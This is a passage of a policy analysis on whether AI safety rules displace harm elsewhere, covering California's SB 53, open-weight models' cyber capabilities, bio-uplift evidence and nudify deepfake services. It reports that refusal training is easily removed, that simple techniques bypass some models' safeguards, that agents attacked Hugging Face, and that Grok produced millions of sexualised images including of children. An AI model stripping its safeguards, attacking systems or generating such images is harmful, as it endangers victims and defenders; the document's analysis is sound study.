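Both companies have since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) says six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

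SB 53 doesn't require any of this. It only makes a company describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they were involved, so companies choose their own evaluators. These arrangements are still a large improvement on published documents alone, and METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. The White House accord would add outside auditors at all six companies, but nobody can fine a company that misses the deadline. Among the American states with such laws, Illinois has gone furthest by making independent audits compulsory.

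### Whether rules hand the lead to someone else

Leakage could still occur through competition. If a rule slows careful companies and a careless one overtakes them, the accidents they would have had may happen at the careless company instead. This is the strongest reason to worry about laws that bind only some developers. How much it matters depends on how much the rules slow the companies they bind, and on who could overtake them.

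SB 53 probably costs the companies it covers little, though nobody seems to have published a careful measurement. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. They can also meet its reporting duties with the safety documents they normally release with a new model. Suppose that compliance takes 50 people at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend about 0.1% of its sales on compliance, while one just above the law's $500 million threshold would spend about 5%. The threshold therefore exempts the smaller developers, which a fixed cost would hurt most. But if the law costs little because companies already do what it requires, it also won't change their conduct much.

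The type of delay also matters. If a rule makes a company hold each finished model for a month while it works on the next, the company stays one month behind for as long as the rule lasts. A rule that slows all of its development by 10% puts it another 1.2 months behind every year, and would erase a six-month lead in five years. SB 53 imposes neither kind of delay, because a company may publish its report on the day it releases the model.

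European rules have delayed some products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation, while Apple held back several AI features there. Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection and Apple's about competition law, so neither case shows the effect of the AI Act's safety duties. While European customers waited, both companies released their products elsewhere and continued development in the United States.

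OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The state passed a weaker law, SB 53, and in November 2026 its attorney general still described it as home to many of the leading AI companies. California may still have suffered smaller losses, such as a new research office that opened in Texas instead. But moving its headquarters would not free a company from SB 53, which defines developers by their computing power and revenue, not their location. To avoid the law, the company would probably have to stop doing business in the state.

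Supporters of regulation also reply that very few organisations could take the lead. A company would need to run roughly 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, for a year to carry out 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments, and the most advanced models need far more. Nearly all the American companies that can afford this also sell to Californians, so they must obey the same law as their rivals. Chinese developers are the main exception, and they have much less computing power.

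This reply holds for the most advanced models but is weaker when the threshold is fixed, for the reason Toner gives. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost $35 million after four years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the threshold. Raising it would keep the law focused on the leading developers but exempt other companies whose models are no less dangerous than before.

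The lead is also only a few months in some areas, so a rule that seriously slowed American companies could end it. Current laws are too light to do that, so the handicap argument is stronger against a pause or a long licensing process than against them.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A law might also make AI less safe without helping any outsider. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how. In the paper's model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist then adapts it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. Both can pay to make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

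In a simple version with invented numbers, let g be the safety that the general developer adds and d the safety that the specialist adds. The product's total safety is S = g + d. Each unit brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

general developer's profit = 2S − g²

specialist's profit = 2S − d²

Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety, because any more would cost more than it earns. Total safety is 2 units, and each company makes a profit of 3.

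Now a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6. The general developer moves first and knows that the specialist will have to comply. If the general developer adds no safety, the specialist must supply all 1.6 units, and the general developer earns 3.2 at no cost. That is more than the 3 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. It has no reason to exceed the legal minimum, so the product is less safe than it was without the law.

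| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| General model must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| General model must reach 1.2 and finished product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, any requirement between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety if it applies only to the specialist. Requirements on both companies can increase safety and raise both companies' profits, because each benefits from the other's investment and can now count on it.

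The result is a problem for people who, like Andreessen Horowitz, want to regulate AI use instead of AI development, because a weak rule on use alone is the kind that backfires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on the general developer. In a numerical example by Laufer and colleagues, regulating the general developer alone made products slightly safer. But in their model, companies can't evade the minimum level of safety. A duty to publish a framework is much looser, and we can't tell from the model how much safety it adds.

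The game has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. SingularityHub's *Weak AI Regulation Could Be Worse Than None at All* points out that weak rules backfire in fewer circumstances when customers will pay much more for performance than for safety. The game is also a poor guide to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim was not a customer of the AI model under test. If safety brings in no revenue, companies have little reason to invest in it voluntarily, so a weak rule displaces less voluntary effort.

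### Weak laws as a step to stronger ones

Some supporters value SB 53 mainly for what it could lead to. New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws, and Illinois added compulsory audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments have to choose between acting before they understand the risks and acting too late. A law that makes companies disclose what they know could help with that choice. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report recommends stronger evaluation and better incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

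CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a California proposal to slow AI development and manage its risks better. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53.

However, it is hard to credit SB 53 for this change. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, and much of the later evidence came from outside researchers, journalists and subpoenas. A serious accident might have produced the same demand for tougher rules in a state with no AI law. SB 53 probably helped in less visible ways, by giving officials experience and lawmakers a text to amend.

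A weak law can also take the place of a stronger one. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 as proof that the governor had acted. A former OpenAI employee told the site that the vetoed bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Supporters of weak laws can answer that the stronger bill had already failed, so the alternative to SB 53 was no law.

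The greater danger is a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would do this, according to CSIS. If Congress copied SB 53, which is only a first step, and stopped states from going further, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits and California could not fix its definition of an incident.

From January 2027, SB 53 will provide some evidence by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the office's interpretation of the law, the attack on Hugging Face was not a critical safety incident.

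## Open-weight models and attackers outside the rules

Safety laws for large developers affect a criminal only while the criminal depends on one of those developers. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers may use a closed model under a false name or buy access from an illegal reseller, but the company that runs the model can still cut off their access. If they download an open-weight model instead, they no longer need its developer.

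### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers, and can ban a customer who spreads an attack over many conversations. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them for every user at once or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling the computers that run the model. Once the weights are public, people can run copies on machines the developer can't monitor, and nobody can recall those copies.

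Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they reach the user, but anyone who can modify the model can also modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

Some open-weight models hardly refuse to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Closed models are vulnerable too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google, though those companies can fix the weaknesses.

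### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's main hacking test has 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding flaws in programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen are suitable for a technical person with little security training, 25 for someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the best closed models by about five months.

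AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Based on the two tests, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

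The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, $1,000 would buy a criminal 80 tasks on Claude Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 on V4-Pro. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

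These tests were limited in that nobody defended the simulated network and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had fewer networks than short tasks and considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also does not predict when they will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

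Other researchers measure the lag differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a general index of ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index for hacking alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matches an open-weight model with the closed one most like it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on another general index.

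| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
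| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have trained their open-weight models on the public questions, or on very similar tasks, which would make the models look better than they are. The private figure could also be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well.

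The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison, and it is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

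### What Kimi K3 could do

AISI and CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, a few days before its weights were due for release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives results from the simulated network and from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score.

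| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to take full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. That may be enough for an attacker who can try again, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first failures, which nobody did in the simulation.

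The comparison also overstates how useful the closed models would be to criminals, because the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

The Decoder suggests that American safeguards may have limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on answers from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have been missing from the training data. This is conjecture about an alleged practice, but if it is right, safeguards on a closed model also weaken the open-weight models that copy it, and leakage could be negative.

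Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on one of the firm's test suites for long attacks.

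### What a few months are worth

Without safeguards on closed models, attackers would get each new ability on the day of its release. Even perfect safeguards would delay them only until an open-weight model had the same ability, so the longest possible delay is roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models. Stolen or resold accounts shorten the delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in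 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI and the government testers found similarly weak safeguards in other Chinese models.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly an open-weight model could do this. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. Within 48 hours, and for about $1,000 in computing each time, the model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks would have exposed files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page prepared for the purpose.

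The whole experiment cost more than $100,000, and spending about as much on Chrome produced no working attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. A real attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page.

Organisations install fixes much more slowly than that. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them, and about 8% were still unfixed after a year. These figures predate the current models, and some organisations have probably become faster since.

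A rough calculation shows how much the lag helps defenders at that speed. Suppose a new closed model helps defenders find an old flaw and publish a fix after 60 days, half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the fix every 55 days, and attackers can use the flaw as soon as an open-weight model matches the closed one.

| Lag | Computers still vulnerable when attackers catch up | Average exposure per computer |
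|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 139 days |
| 64 days | 95% | 75 days |
| 4 months | 46% | 36 days |
| 7 months | 15% | 12 days |

On these assumptions, a four-month lag removes about three-quarters of the exposure. A 64-day lag, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, removes a little under half. If defenders wait for the first attacks before they start looking, the exposure is 139 days in every row. The calculation understates how long slow organisations take to patch, because it leaves only 1% of computers vulnerable a year after the fix, while Verizon found 8% of flaws still open.

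It also covers only flaws that existed when the closed model appeared. Once attackers have a model that can turn fixes into attacks, they can exploit each new fix within two days, while only half of organisations install the fix within 55. Keeping the next closed model away from criminals doesn't prevent this. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, and then sending them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow.

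Frontier models have meanwhile improved again. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, counted from the NCSC's publication date, criminals could download something equivalent between April and July 2027.

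### Attacks so far

At the beginning of November 2026, there was less evidence of harm than the test results would suggest. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a proportional rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

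Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools, which security professionals had built for authorised testing, with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. In the NCSC's view, good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

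The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it. The automated tools were also spreading then, and because anyone in the world could download the model on the same day, there is no unaffected group to compare against.

A rule on closed models can reach people who buy access through resellers, because the company that runs the model can find and close their accounts. The NCSC has not said what share of attackers these customers make up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of AI-assisted attacks use resold access, that companies block half of those, and that 70% of the blocked attacks are then carried out with an open-weight model. The rule prevents 6% of all AI-assisted attacks (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). The share that switches is probably high for attacks on old weaknesses, since a model several months behind the frontier is good enough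 to exploit them. Delaying attackers' access to the newest models helps more against attacks that only those models can carry out.

Hosting companies might be another place to intervene. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so many people will rent a machine or use a ready-made service to run it. Regulation can bind a hosting company that has a reputation and assets to lose, and the company could monitor for misuse much as a closed developer does. Hosts may not be doing this now, since Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider they used, including Z.ai. Criminals who have their own hardware or find a careless host would still escape such checks.

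Experts disagree about how alarming the record is. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. When he made this argument, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of forced repairs.

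### Novices and biology

The harm from cyberattacks on individual companies usually depends on how many attacks there are, and organisations can repair much of the damage. A virus made with AI's help could cause severe harm in a single release. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be used to judge other abilities, so open-weight models' lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in hacking.

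The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

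Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The trial also tested novices, while the people most able to cause an epidemic may already have some training.

The trial's models date from mid-2025, and by April 2026 open-weight models had overtaken the leading mid-2025 models on Epoch AI's general index. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about abilities that anyone can now download, but it can't show what newer models add. Even a small improvement would matter if many people tried. In the invented example of 1,000 capable people with a combined yearly risk of 9.5%, multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 would raise the combined risk to about 13%.

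### Chinese developers that limit misuse

American safety laws have little hold over Chinese developers, but some have taken precautions anyway. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the calculation above, adding two weeks to a four-month lag would cut the average computer's exposure by about six days. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added screening, monitoring and trained refusals, and that critics doubted these safeguards would still work once people could alter the model.

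Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce the published model's knowledge of them, a method that does not depend on monitoring users. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model failed about twice as often, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between versions.

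Every copy of the model lacks the knowledge Moonshot left out, which makes the omission harder to get around than a filter on Moonshot's servers. Someone with enough data, skill and computing power could still teach the model that knowledge, though the effort required would stop more beginners than experts. Leaving it out may also have made the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks.

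Neither company has to keep up this restraint. The Next Web's earlier article cites the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, who says China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Voluntary restraint still lowers leakage while it lasts, because an attacker who leaves a closed American model finds a slightly weaker or later replacement.

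### Whether to restrict open weights

Supporters of restrictions point out that publication can't be undone. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Anthropic now names safety as its main worry about open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models and would gain from limits on free competitors.

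Opponents answer that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face, which has an interest in open-weight models because it distributes them, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Z.ai says small security teams and volunteer programmers should not have to depend on the few companies that control the best closed models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and safety researchers need access to weights for some experiments. Mozilla also points to uses with little commercial appeal, such as Māori speech models and a phone app that identifies diseased cassava plants offline. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

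A ban on open-weight models by the United States alone would do little to keep them from attackers. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States barred Amazon from publishing its model, criminals could still use Kimi, which is better. A ban on downloading Chinese models would restrict American hospitals and universities but have almost no effect on ransomware gangs.

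A narrower rule could stop companies from publishing a model that is well ahead of every existing open-weight model. If an American developer released the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would drop to zero, and in the calculation above the average computer's exposure would rise from 36 days to 139. The rule would place little burden on the leading American companies at the moment, because they already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. It would have to be updated with every important Chinese release, and it would lose its purpose if a Chinese developer reached the frontier and published the weights.

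## Sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images

Open-weight image models that can make sexual pictures are already public, so a ban on publishing new ones would not take the existing ones away from anyone. People use these models to make child abuse images and sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Most large AI companies block both in their own products, but hobbyists and small businesses make so many of both that rules on the large companies can look pointless.

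### How many images and victims

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos accounted for the growth. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. If the yearly totals are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) reports that 65% of the AI-made videos belonged to the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

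These figures cover only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) says 491 reports contained realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193. Those 491 were less than 0.2% of the 312,030 reports of abuse images that the charity confirmed that year.

More children are also reporting fake images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* reports that a British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That figure excludes victims who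 never found out.

Many people make sexual deepfakes with nudify services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, identified 181 websites with a combined 40.1 million unique visitors a month. In 2023 the research company Graphika had counted 24 million for 34 providers. The methods differed, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

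Traffic estimates also depend heavily on which sites researchers include. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, recorded just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's top ten averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter. ISD included face-swapping and photo-editing sites that some visitors use innocently.

### The companies behind the services

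The supply chain starts with open image models trained on huge collections of web images, including pornography. Volunteers adapt the models to depict particular people, and ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 such versions available for download. Small businesses run websites using such models and sell images for as little as $1 each, often after a few free ones.

Other people make the images as a hobby. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a non-commercial online community that lets its members target anyone. Hobbyists who run a model on their own computers don't need a payment company or a web host, so pressure on those companies can't stop them.

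The law can reach the commercial services more easily because they depend on companies that obey it. The website delivery company Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites ISD studied. Indicator found that six of the ten leading sites it studied let users sign in with a Google account. Many sites display card companies' logos, but ISD found that some send card payments through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for banks to see what customers are buying. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream suppliers knew how these sites were using their services.

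Each supplier could make these sites harder to reach or run, but would have little effect acting alone. Search engines brought a quarter of visits to ISD's top ten sites, links on other websites 16%, social media 3.6% and display advertisements 2.7%. More than half of visits were direct, for instance from people who typed the address or had saved it. Operators can also switch hosts quickly, and many run several sites, so they still have others if one closes. As with piracy, suppliers may have to close many routes at once to have much effect.

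Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 over advertisements for nudify apps. Yet Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms after 10 September that year, and more than 25,000 in all of 2025. The lawsuit may have stopped one advertiser, but others continued to advertise.

App stores have also carried nudify apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The companies removed most of them. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June. In July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight more apps and that Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

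Apple then explicitly banned apps that hide a nudify feature inside an ordinary photo editor. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a later Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps with such hidden features. Sherman works for a group that campaigns for legal action against the app stores. Removing the openly labelled apps probably still helped, because someone searching for one now has to know which harmless-looking app to choose.

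### What the laws forbid

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

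The removal duty applies to services that host users' material, such as social media. It probably doesn't cover a nudify site that sends a picture only to the customer who ordered it. The Act therefore does more to limit the spread of an image than to prevent someone from making it, and the victim has to find the image before asking for its removal.

British law covers more of the supply chain. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult or ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, made it an offence to supply nudify tools. But many suppliers are hard to prosecute. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied. They were registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered only in a country with transparent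 ownership rules.

The British regulator Ofcom can act against some of these businesses through the companies they rely on. It can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop working with a platform, or internet providers to block it. App stores are largely outside its powers. According to the law firm Katten, so are some chatbots that talk only to their own user, don't search the web and can't generate pornography.

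Minnesota has passed its own law against nudify tools. Elon Musk challenged it in court, and a judge ruled against him in September 2026. The technology blog Techdirt accepts that the state has good reason to act but objects that the law also covers images made with consent. A court that agreed with this objection could strike down the law even if the law was reducing abuse.

### What happened when a large site closed

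The best evidence on enforcement is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a critical service provider. The site had opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum, so there was already reason to expect its users to move to another site.

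The researchers followed three other websites until the end of September 2025. For each site, they estimated how activity in the deepfake section would have developed without the House vote and the closure. They based the estimate on a weighted average of activity in sections for other kinds of pornography, which had closely matched activity in the deepfake section before the vote.

| Section | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
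|---|---|
| Deepfakes, first site | 737 more posts |
| AI-generated images, second site | 103 more posts |
| Requests, third site | 3,294 more posts |

The second site also had sections for faked images and for celebrities, and neither changed significantly. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the third site, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

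These results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a large fall in activity on the other sites, but much weaker evidence that either event caused the rise. Activity on the first site began to outpace the comparison sections in mid-March, before both events. AI tools were also improving that year, which would have increased posts in the deepfake sections more than in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. MrDeepfakes had hosted about 49,000 posts over its seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if all its users had moved to the first site, they would probably not have produced 737 extra posts a week.

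Leakage from the closure could therefore be close to or above 1, but this study can't measure it. The study also covers only the announcement of the Take It Down Act. Its data end almost eight months before the removal duty began, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were removing images.

Nobody seems to have published a sound evaluation of the removal duty, the British offences or the more recent closures. The US Justice Department seized several deepfake sites in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, New York prosecutors seized 12 more, which showed the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). Removing those images may help the people in them even if visitors move to other sites, but only if nobody reposts them.

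### When Grok allowed the images

Musk's company xAI showed what can happen when a large developer doesn't block sexual images. In December 2025 it let all users of the social media platform X make and edit images with its chatbot, Grok. People began replying to women's photographs by publicly asking Grok to undress them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The nonprofit based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised.

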